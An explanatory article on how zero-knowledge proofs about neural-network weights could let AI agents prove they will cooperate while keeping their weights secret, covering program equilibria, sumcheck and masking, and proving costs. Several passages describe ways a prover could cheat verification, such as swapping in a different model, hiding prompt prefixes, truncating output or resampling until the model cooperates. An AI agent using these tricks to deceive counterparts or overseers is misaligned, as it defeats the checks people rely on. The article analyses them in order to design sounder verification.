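# Zero-knowledge proofs about model weights as a basis for cooperation between AI agents

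## Why would an agent prove facts about itself instead of showing its weights?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a neural network can use one to prove a chosen fact about the network's weights (the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, determine what the network computes) while keeping the weights secret. One proposed use is cooperation between AI agents that act for different owners and have no particular reason to trust each other. Game theorists showed in the 1980s that two computer programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a situation where self-interest would otherwise rule it out. A neural-network agent has reasons not to let others read its weights, but a proof might still give the other agent the assurance it needs to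 cooperate.

### Programs that read each other

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Mutual cooperation gives each player R = 3, and mutual defection gives each P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0.

| Payoffs (row player, column player) | Cooperate | Defect |
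|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Talking beforehand does not help, because there is no penalty for breaking a promise in a game with only one round.

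A program game keeps these payoffs, but each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other program's text as input and outputs an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, called a pair of submitted programs a program equilibrium if neither player gains by switching alone. His example for the prisoner's dilemma is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces this program to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

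In the program game, a player who switches to defection changes the text that the other program reads, and so changes what that program does, whereas in the ordinary game the switch doesn't affect the other player's action. Submitting a program also commits its owner to a course of action, which can be conditional.

Tennenholtz's second theorem, which game theorists would call a folk theorem, extends the result to any game. A player's threat point is the best payoff the player can still get when all the others choose their strategies to minimise it. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some set of strategies, possibly randomised, would produce it and every player gets at least their threat point. The construction generalises the one-line program by having everyone submit the same text, which lists each player's agreed strategy and a punishment for each possible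 deviator. If one player's text differs from the rest, the others carry out that player's punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is defection and the threat point is 1, so many outcomes besides equal cooperation can be stable. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on these games at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the constant cooperator averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the other player 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. This is stable because 1.8 is still more than the 1 that follows a deviation, and it would stay stable until the second player cooperated less than a third of the time. Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium: if both programs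 defect regardless of the other's code, neither player has a reason to switch.

### Three ways to test the other side

These equilibria depend on conditional cooperators, programs that cooperate only if the other program passes a stated test. The three main designs in the literature differ in the information they require about the other program.

The equality test, Tennenholtz's one-line program, only compares two texts. Its owner never gets the payoff of 0, because any program that passes the test is the same program and cooperates too. But the test is extremely brittle. Both sides defect if one copy has an extra space or puts the rule's two clauses in the opposite order. Even the programs written by the idea's two inventors, Howard and McAfee, would have defected on each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*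 that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

FairBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues published in 2014 and whose central result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, looks for a reason instead of a likeness. It searches for a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it; it cooperates if there is one and defects if there is none. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect on a cooperating FairBot. Two FairBots facing each other seem bound to go in circles, since each must prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, breaks the circle. Write □X for "there is a proof of X". Löb's theorem holds that if the axioms prove "□X implies X", they prove X itself. Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates"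 and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". The code of the two programs gives

□A → B and □B → A.

A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each half, so

□(A and B) → (A and B),

and by Löb's theorem "A and B" is provable. Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, even if their authors wrote them in different languages.

FairBot as defined cannot be run, because no procedure can determine in general whether a proof exists. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length k still cooperates with another such FairBot when k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write this program out in full. It tries every string of up to k characters in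 alphabetical order, a search whose length grows exponentially with k. LaVictoire and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over to bounded programs, including those for PrudentBot, a stricter variant of FairBot that also defects against programs that cooperate with everyone, but Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing logic was adequate for that.

The third design, from *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), needs no logic. The program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain with "cooperate". That answer passes back up through every level, so the two programs cooperate for certain. The chain takes about 1/ε runs on average, or twenty for ε = 0.05, and without ε it would never end.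 Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

A small ε costs time, and a large one invites exploitation. Suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability x. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and with the payoffs above the other player's average works out at

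1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

At x = 1 this equals 3. Full cooperation is the best reply as long as the curve is rising at that point, where its slope is 1 − 3ε, so ε must be at most 1/3. (Oesterheld's 2022 note has a looser bound of 2/3 because its payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 4.) Above 1/3, a program can gain by defecting occasionally. At ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six earns slightly more than 3, while one that always defects earns only 2.6.

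In the same note, Oesterheld showed that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, whichever branch it takes, and Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate, as before. The equality test cooperates with neither. Two developers who have never spoken could therefore submit different programs that still cooperate, provided each program can prove things about the other or run it.

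### When the program is a neural network

By definition, a player's program in a program game doesn't have to be source code that a person could read. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights among what can serve as a program, along with software, company bylaws and constitutions. A developer could in principle offer its model's weights in exchange for the other side's.

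Anyone who reads a one-line program can see its condition for cooperating. In a large network, whatever plays the part of that condition is spread across billions of weights, none of which means anything alone. This affects FairBot most, because it has to prove that its opponent will cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving things about the output of a large neural network "may be difficult or impossible". Oesterheld has the same doubt about ordinary software, and he told the AXRP podcast that he sees the proof-based work partly as a metaphor for agents who have good grounds for their beliefs about each other.

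The equality test would work on weights, since comparing two files is easy, and two copies of one model could use it now. But it would fail between models from different developers, and even between a model and its lightly retrained successor, because changing a single number makes the files unequal. Simulation looks more promising. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for this case because a program can run another program without understanding it. However, an agent would need the other model's weights to run it.

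Disclosing weights has drawbacks that the theory of program games leaves out. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can use the model for anything, so a developer that discloses them gives away the product of an expensive training run. Disclosure would be a strategic risk even if nobody cared about the commercial loss. A party that can simulate the model in a prisoner's dilemma can also simulate it in a negotiation, as often as it likes, and look for the offer or wording that makes it yield. Many financial trades already have algorithms on both sides. As Oesterheld told AXRP, trading firms keep these algorithms hidden because the game is close to zero-sum and a competitor would profit from knowing how they work.

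*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where the risk of revealing too much blocks a deal that both sides would prefer. Country 1 offers country 2 a division of some territory, and a refusal means war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 fights. Inspectors could verify the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. That would make a sneak attack worthwhile for country 1, which otherwise wouldn't risk one because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right guess would help. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that proof of country 2's strength alone would have prevented.

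DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which a player reveals its private information only to a counterpart whose own program binds it to the agreed outcome. This prevents the sneak attack within the game, but the counterpart still learns everything. A narrower remedy in the same example would be for country 2 to prove the strength of its army without revealing the army's location.

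### What an agent would want to hide

Extortion gives the clearest reason for an agent to prove facts about itself instead of showing its weights. An agent that refuses to give in to threats sometimes suffers for it, but it gains over time because fewer people threaten it. Still, almost any sensible agent should give in when the threatened harm is vast and the demand is small. The agent is best off if it would give in above some very high threshold but others believe it never would. It therefore has a reason to hide that threshold, which is encoded somewhere in its weights.

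Suppose an extortioner demands 100 from an agent, and making a credible threat of size h costs the extortioner h/10. The agent gives in to threats of size 600 or more. An extortioner who knows this can make one threat of size 600, spending 60 to collect 100. Now suppose the extortioner knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2,000. A threat of size h in that range succeeds with probability h/2,000, so it brings in h/20 on average but costs h/10, which loses money at every size. Keeping this one number secret is enough to make extortion unprofitable here, and showing the weights would end that protection. Showing them could also expose other details of how the agent decides. For instance, if it stops deliberating after a fixed amount of computation, an opponent who knows the amount can construct a situation just complicated enough to make it decide badly.

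Economists have an objection to this kind of secrecy. When players can verifiably disclose a fact, those with the most favourable facts do so, which makes the silent ones look worse, so the next most favourable group discloses too. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite the classic result that, under a range of conditions, everyone ends up acting as if all the information were public. For example, an agent with a threshold of 1,900 would like to prove that it is above 1,500, and an agent that offers no such proof begins to look as if its threshold is lower. The process can stall if disclosure takes substantial resources, or if nobody can be sure that a silent agent was able to disclose. Both conditions seem likely to hold for large neural networks at present, so there is still a case for secrecy, but it is weaker than it first appears and would weaken further if proofs took fewer resources.

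The agent still has to show that it will cooperate. Secrecy that protects a threshold would hide a plan to defect just as well, and a conditional cooperator has to defect if it learns nothing about the other side. Letting the other side test the model with questions does not solve this because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, a player whose opponent sees only its behaviour on test inputs can do as it pleases on every other input.

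### Proving only that one fact

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other side only needs to know that this agent will cooperate in this game. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agent's owner prove that fact without revealing anything else about the weights. Running a check on an encrypted copy of the weights can achieve the same result. The prover has to be careful about which facts it agrees to prove, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal much more than a single one. For example, each answer to "does the model give in to a threat of size h?" can halve the range in which the threshold lies, so twenty answers could identify it among a million possible values.

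A zero-knowledge proof can replace readable source code only if there is an exact mathematical claim to prove. The prediction that an agent will cooperate is too inexact, but the agent could prove that a network with certain fixed weights outputs "cooperate" when given a certain input. That proof covers only that input, so whether it can be used to predict the agent's behavior depends on how closely the input matches the one the model receives when it plays.

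The proof also needs to be linked to the agent that acts. In Tennenholtz's setting this link is guaranteed, because the computer that shows each program to the other also runs both of them. In other settings, a proof covers only a particular set of weights, and their owner could prove a favorable fact about a cooperative model and then use a different model in the actual interaction. Showing source code to the other side has the same weakness.

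Finally, the proven statement has to be strong enough to support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, pure program equilibria can produce only the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, so the statement must rule out a hidden switch to defection. Proving unconditional cooperation is not enough either, because the opponent then knows that defecting will earn 5. The useful statement is that the model cooperates if the other side proves the same about itself. But if each agent waits for the other's proof, they face a circularity much like that of the two FairBots.

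## How can a fact about a neural network be proved without revealing the weights?

To prove that a hidden model outputs "cooperate" for a certain input, its owner proves a statement of this form:

I know weights w that match the commitment C, and f(w, x) = y.

Here f is the network's architecture, x is the input and y is the output. C is a weight commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. (It is not a commitment in the game theory sense, which is a kind of promise.) Only the weights w are secret, and both sides know the rest. A proof of this statement is called a proof of inference, because running a trained network is usually called inference.

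A zero-knowledge proof must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that a prover with a true statement convinces the verifier by following the protocol. Soundness means that a prover has only a small chance, called the soundness error, of convincing the verifier of a false statement, whatever it sends. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this precisely by requiring a simulator, a procedure that has the statement but not the weights and still produces records of the exchange that look just like real ones. The verifier could have run the simulator alone, so it can't have learned anything else about the weights from the real exchange.

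The words "I know" are needed because a fingerprint is much shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights share any given fingerprint, even though nobody can find two that do. Claiming only that a matching set exists would therefore mean very little. The proof needs a stronger form of soundness, in which only a prover that has matching weights can convince the verifier. Zero knowledge doesn't hide what the output y reveals about the weights, since y is part of the statement.

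### Whole numbers instead of floating point

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. On a graphics processor, the order varies with the software and with how many requests the processor handles together. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system for large language models and points out that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs in the sense that a proof requires. A tiny difference can change one token (a word-piece that a language model reads or writes), and then every later token changes too.

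The prover therefore works with a quantised model, a version of the network that uses whole-number arithmetic. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues write each real number as S(q − z), where q is a whole number and the scale S and offset z are usually the same throughout a layer. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, the number 0.37 becomes 37 and 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440 in units of 0.0001. To get back to units of 0.01, the quantised model divides by 100 and rounds to 44, which represents 0.44. The true product is 0.444, so rounding loses some accuracy. The proof applies only to the quantised model.

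Rounding is awkward because the proof can directly handle only addition and multiplication. Qu and colleagues have the prover supply the rounded result and then prove that it is correct. Here the prover supplies the quotient 44 and the remainder 40, and proves that 4,440 = 100 × 44 + 40 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without the second condition, the prover could claim a quotient of 43 and a remainder of 140.

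The prover and verifier do all of this arithmetic modulo a prime p, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of p. This keeps the numbers small and gives the verifier a finite set from which to draw random ones. However, 26 and 123 are equal modulo 97, so a prover could pass one off as the other. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach a quarter of that. Sable therefore bounds the quantities in each step so that none can grow large enough to wrap around.

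### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string, and nobody can find two inputs that give the same string. If the owner hashed the whole file of weights at once, a verifier would need the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The owner cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. The root is the commitment. To show one block out of a million, the owner sends the block and the 20 hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

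Sumcheck, the protocol that checks the matrix products, needs the value at a random point of a polynomial that passes through all the weights, not just single weights. For the two weights 3 and 5, that polynomial is the line 3 + 2t, which equals 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The prover puts an encoding of the weights into the tree. In this small case, the encoding could be the line's values at many points. Changing one weight would give a different line, and two different lines share at most one point, so almost every value in the tree would change. A few random checks are then enough to catch a list of values that doesn't come from a single line.

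Opening the commitment at a point means revealing the polynomial's value there and proving that this value is consistent with C. In Sable, the prover combines neighbouring entries of the encoded list in random proportions, which halves the list, and repeats this until one number is left. The verifier spot-checks the halvings against the tree, and another sumcheck links the last number to the value at the requested point.

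A commitment to hidden weights also has to withstand guessing. With two weights modulo 97, anyone could hash all 9,409 possible pairs and see which one matches. A real model has far too many weights to guess this way, but an outsider could still hash every publicly released model to check whether the agent uses one of them. The prover prevents this by mixing a random number into each block before hashing it.

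### A sumcheck worked by hand

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of weights times inputs. Take a single such sum, with weights (3, 5) and input (2, 4), so that the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The input also defines a line, 2 + 2t, and the product of the two lines is

g(t) = (3 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t².

Since g(0) = 6 is the first term of the sum and g(1) = 20 is the second, the claim that the output is 26 is the same as the claim that g(0) + g(1) = 26. Working modulo 97, the two sides proceed as follows:

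1. The prover claims the total 26 and sends the coefficients 6, 10 and 4.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 96, say t = 10, and finds g(10) = 506, which is 21 modulo 97.
4. The prover opens the weight commitment at t = 10, which gives 23. The verifier works out the input's value there, 22, and checks that 23 × 22 is also 21 modulo 97.

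Suppose the prover claims 27 instead. It has to send a quadratic h with h(0) + h(1) = 27, which can't be g. The difference h − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, so it has at most two roots modulo the prime 97. So h agrees with g at no more than 2 of the 97 points, and at any other point the last check fails. The soundness error is 2/97, or about 2%.

A cheating prover can achieve that 2%. The quadratic h(t) = 57 + 46t + 61t² gives h(0) + h(1) = 221, which is 27 modulo 97, and it agrees with g at t = 10 and t = 20. A prover that knew the verifier would draw 10 could send this quadratic and have the false total accepted, so the verifier must draw its number after the prover has sent the quadratic.

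Longer sums take more rounds. The prover labels each of the 2ⁿ terms with n binary digits, and each round replaces one digit with a random number, which halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The soundness error is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the number of values the verifier can draw. Sable draws from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values, so the error for 12 rounds with quadratic polynomials is less than one in 10³⁵.

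A full matrix product has millions of entries, so the verifier checks one random weighted combination of them. If any entry is wrong, the combination is almost certainly wrong too. One sumcheck reduces the claim about the combination to one value of the weights and one value of the layer's input. The prover opens the commitment for the weight value. The input value becomes a claim about the output of the previous layer, so the protocol works backwards through the network until it reaches x, which the verifier knows. The sumcheck takes far less work than the multiplication. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, the multiplication takes about 69 billion steps, and the sumcheck takes a small multiple of 34 million.

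### Looking up the other functions

A network applies functions between its matrix products that additions and multiplications can't express exactly, such as exponentials and square roots. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lists the values of each such function at 65,536 inputs in a public table. The prover then has to show that every input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones.

One common way of doing this comes from a 2022 paper by the cryptographer Ulrich Haböck. Suppose the prover used the values a₁, …, a_N, and let m(v) be the number of times it used the table entry v. If all the values are in the table, then

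1/(X − a₁) + … + 1/(X − a_N) = the sum of m(v)/(X − v) over all entries v.

For example, if the prover used 2, 2 and 5, both sides are 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5). If it also used 7, which is not in the table, the left side contains 1/(X − 7), and no choice of counts can produce that term on the right. The two sides are then different functions, so the verifier will almost certainly see a difference at a random X. For input-output pairs, the prover first combines each pair into one number, input + β × output, where β is another random number from the verifier.

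Modular arithmetic also leaves a loophole in lookups. If the prover uses the same forbidden value a exactly p times, the extra terms add up to p/(X − a), which is zero modulo p. Proving a run on 16,384 tokens in Sable takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than p. Solberg therefore splits them into batches of at most about a billion and counts each batch separately.

Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, needs a different approach because each result depends on the whole row, and no table could list every possible row. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) first subtracts from each score in a row the constant that makes the exponentials add up to 1. Proving that the constant is right would be hard, so the verifier checks that the exponentials add up to 1 instead. *zkLLM* then splits each exponential by digits. For example, e^(−0.37) is e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.07), so two tables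 of ten entries can replace one table of a hundred.

Lookups also handle the remainders from rounding. To prove that 40 lies between −50 and 49, the prover shows that it is in a table of the hundred integers in that range.

### Replacing the verifier's draws with a hash

In the protocol so far, the verifier has to be present to draw a number in each round. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed this requirement in 1986. The prover hashes the statement and all its messages so far, and uses the result as the next random number. It can then write out the whole proof as a single message, which anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes.

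The hash has to cover everything the prover could otherwise adjust. If it covered only C and x in the example above, the prover would know t = 10 before choosing its quadratic, and could send 57 + 46t + 61t². If the hash also covers the quadratic, any change to the quadratic changes t.

A cheating prover can still try different false quadratics in private until the hash gives a value that lets one pass. With only 97 possible values, that would take about fifty attempts. In general, computing Q hashes multiplies the prover's chance of success by at most Q. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³, so even a prover that computed a billion billion hashes would have less than a one in eight trillion chance of cheating successfully.

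### Why a short proof isn't automatically a secret one

The steps so far make the proof complete and sound, but they don't make it zero-knowledge. When the prover opened the commitment at t = 10 and revealed 23, the verifier learned that

−9w₁ + 10w₂ = 23 (modulo 97),

where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. This leaves 97 possible pairs. If a second proof opens the same commitment at t = 4, the verifier sees the value 11 and learns that −3w₁ + 4w₂ = 11. The two equations together give w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 5. In an example this small, the quadratic gives the weights away even sooner, because g(0) = 6 is the first weight times an input that the verifier knows to be 2.

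Proofs about a large model also leak its weights, but more slowly. Sable as built is not zero-knowledge, and each proof shows the verifier a random sample of the encoded weights. Half of the encoded weights are enough to reconstruct all the original ones. Solberg calculates that a verifier could recover every weight by linear algebra after about 19,000 proofs, and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

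The remedy is to add random numbers that leave the total unchanged but hide everything else. In the example, the prover picks a secret random number s and replaces the line through the weights with

3 + 2t + s × t(1 − t).

The new term is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the curve still passes through 3 and 5 and the total is still 26. At t = 10, t(1 − t) is −90, or 7 modulo 97, so the opened value becomes 23 + 7s. Across the 97 possible values of s, 23 + 7s takes every value from 0 to 96 exactly once. The verifier is therefore equally likely to see any of these numbers, whatever the weights are. If s = 6, for instance, it sees 65. The verifier must not draw t = 0 or t = 1, because the mask is zero there and the opened value would be one of the weights.

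The prover's polynomial also needs a mask. With s = 6 it is now the cubic 6 + 22t + 4t² − 12t³, and its value at t = 0 still reveals the first weight. Alessandro Chiesa, Michael Forbes and Nicholas Spooner published a zero-knowledge version of sumcheck in 2017 that prevents this leak. In it, the prover first commits to a random polynomial, say m(t) = 40 + 7t + 19t² + 81t³, and announces its total, m(0) + m(1) = 90. The verifier draws another random number, say 5. The prover then sends the original cubic plus 5m(t), which is 12 + 57t + 2t² + 5t³.

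The verifier checks that the masked polynomial's values at 0 and 1, 12 and 76, add up to 26 + 5 × 90, which is 88 modulo 97. The prover then opens the weight commitment at t = 10, giving 65, and the mask at the same point, giving 75. The verifier checks that 65 × 22 + 5 × 75 equals 59 modulo 97, the masked polynomial's value at 10. Because the coefficients of the mask m are random, the masked polynomial's coefficients are too, except that they have to give the right total. The prover can't use the mask to hide a false output, because it has to fix the mask and its total before it learns the multiplier 5.

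A simulator can now produce such a record without knowing the weights. It picks the verifier's random numbers first and then fits a polynomial to them, just as the cheating prover could have done if it had known that t would be 10. This doesn't undermine soundness, because a real prover has to send its polynomial before it knows t.

Each mask protects only a limited number of openings. If the prover opened the commitment at a second point with the same s, the verifier could eliminate s from the two equations and get an equation in the weights alone. The owner therefore has to build enough randomness into the commitment for all the proofs it expects to make. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights this way,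 and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. After that, the owner has to make a new one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a design without this limit, in which the prover checks the openings inside the proof and hides them behind fresh random numbers each time.

Masking may not add much work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company Succinct has built a tool that adds zero knowledge to proofs of this general kind and increases the prover's work by about 3%. This is the company's own figure, and the tool relied on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed.

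Masks hide the contents of a proof, but an observer can also learn from how long the proof takes to produce and whether the prover can produce it at all. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. Song points out that if a company serves a floating-point model but proves statements about the quantised version, the two will sometimes disagree, leaving the company without a proof. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the network, so someone who sends enough requests can learn about those values from the failures. An agent could largely avoid this problem by using the quantised model to make its decisions.

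### What the verifier still has to trust

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a valid proof certifies only the encoded relation, and only under the proof system's security assumptions. The assumptions are the less worrying of these two limits. Sable needs a hash function whose outputs are as unpredictable as random draws and for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Wang's system also assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and Wang notes that this would not protect it against quantum computers.

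Errors in the software seem more likely. If a programmer forgets to check the range of the remainder in the rounding example, a prover can claim 43 instead of 44, and every hash and sumcheck will still pass. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) attributes real attacks on zero-knowledge systems to missing conditions of this kind. Such checks make up as much as 48.7% of the conditions in the machine-learning proofs it examines, so developers have a strong incentive to remove any that look redundant. In Solberg's test, Sable rejected a proof with a forged normalisation step but accepted the same proof after one bound was removed from both the prover and the verifier.

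Anthropic and its collaborators proved FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. The fast verifier has no formal guarantee, although it has agreed with a slower verifier written in Lean on every test. The prover's code hasn't been formally verified either. The unverified prover is a bigger risk to the owner of the weights than to the other side, because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could apply the masks wrongly and leak the weights.

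A valid proof shows that the prover has some weights that match C and give y, but it doesn't show that they belong to any particular known model, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. Anyone can recompute C from public weights, but if the weights are hidden, the verifier has to learn from some other source which model C stands for. The verifier also has to get the lookup tables from an independent source, because a prover that supplied its own could change what the network computes.

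The proof must also cover the complete input and output. A prover could put hidden instructions in front of the prompt, so Solberg requires the verifier to see the full sequence of tokens. The prover could also cut the output short. If a model writes "cooperate only if the other side pays first", a proof that covers only "cooperate" is valid but misleading, so Sable's statement includes the rule for when the output ends.

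When a language model chooses its words partly at random, as is often the case, the statement has to fix the random numbers too. Sable derives them in part from a number the verifier supplies. If the prover could choose the random numbers freely, it could take a model that cooperates once in a hundred runs, run it until it cooperated, and prove only that run.

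## What does it cost to prove that a given model produced an output?

In 2026, proving one reply from a language model with 32 billion parameters (weights) takes about a minute and a half on a single GPU and costs about six cents. In 2024, a proof for a model less than half that size, covering half as much text, took more than thirteen minutes. But the six-cent proof doesn't hide the weights, and the fastest system that hides them normally checks only one token per proof.

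### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

The 2024 figure comes from zkLLM, which proved a forward pass of LLaMa-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on an A100 GPU. A forward pass is one run of the network over a text, predicting the next token at every position. The proof took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but the owner has to do this only once.

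A single proof can cover a 100-token reply, even though the model ran a separate forward pass to generate each token. After the reply is written, the prover runs the network once over the prompt and reply together. Each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, so this pass gives the same predictions as the original 100, and the proof can check every token of the reply against them.

Xia and colleagues describe two systems that prove whole replies in this way, DeepProve and zkAgent (which also proves an agent's use of tools). The published speeds for both are only for very small models running on ordinary processors. One of these models, GPT-2, dates from 2019 and is far too weak to negotiate. DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 86 a minute on a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. zkAgent takes about 0.30 seconds per generated token on GPT-2.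 In 2025, Qu and colleagues needed 21.8 seconds to prove a single forward pass of the same model using zkGPT.

Sable handles models that could. Solberg tested it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, using prompts of random tokens followed by 16 generated tokens. With 4,096 tokens in total, prompt and output together, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. A prompt of ordinary English took the same time, because the prover does the same work whatever the tokens are. Solberg's own software runs the quantised model on the same input in 1.86 seconds, so the proof takes about 50 times as long as the computation it proves. The ratio falls to 41 for a text of 16,384 tokens, and rises to about 90 when the proof is compared with standard serving software running a faster 8-bit version of the model. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 92.5-second proof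 costs 6.4 cents.

Anthropic's FlashProve covers a much larger model and hides its weights. Solberg reports that it proves outputs from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them, so a token uses about 16 billion parameters. FlashProve processes 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100 GPU, or roughly 110 tokens a second. Almost all of those are prompt tokens, though. By default each proof checks a single output token, so the batch yields 24 checked tokens, one every 9.3 seconds. Checking a token takes much longer when its prompt is processed alone. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) report 58.8 seconds in *Maverick* for one token after a 1,024-token prompt. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at about 71 to 93 times what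 an eight-GPU server needs to read the prompt.

The startup Attestable claims a speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which would match these systems. Xia and colleagues list this figure but note that it comes from a company blog post without peer review. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable published its results alongside a $20 million funding announcement in August 2026 and labelled them alpha benchmarks. Sable's rate is 44 tokens a second when prompt tokens are counted, so Attestable's figure is plausible if it counts them too. If Attestable counts only generated tokens, the claim is far stronger, since Solberg's software generates just 27.5 tokens a second for a model of similar size on his GPU without proving anything.

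| System | Model (parameters) | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time | Seconds per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2 (13bn) | One A100 GPU | 2,048, one pass | 803 s | 0.39 | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 (124m) | 16-core processor | Probably 32, one pass | 21.8 s | 0.68 | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 (124m) | Processor only | Whole reply | 174 tokens a minute at best | 0.34 | Billed as zero-knowledge |
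| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 (124m) | Processor only | 512, whole reply | – | 0.30 (generated tokens) | Billed as zero-knowledge |
| Attestable (2026, company's claim) | Gemma 4 (31bn) | One H100 GPU | Up to about 16,000 | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 | Billed as zero-knowledge |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 (32.5bn) | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096, whole reply | 92.5 s | 0.023 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7bn, 16bn per token) | One H100 GPU | 24 × 1,024, one output token each | 223 s | 0.009 | Yes |

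These figures are not directly comparable. The models differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and the three GPT-2 systems ran without a GPU. Xia and colleagues inferred the token count for zkGPT from the size of its matrices. The systems also use different security levels and round their models differently. The last column shows which proofs protect the weights and which one gradually reveals them.

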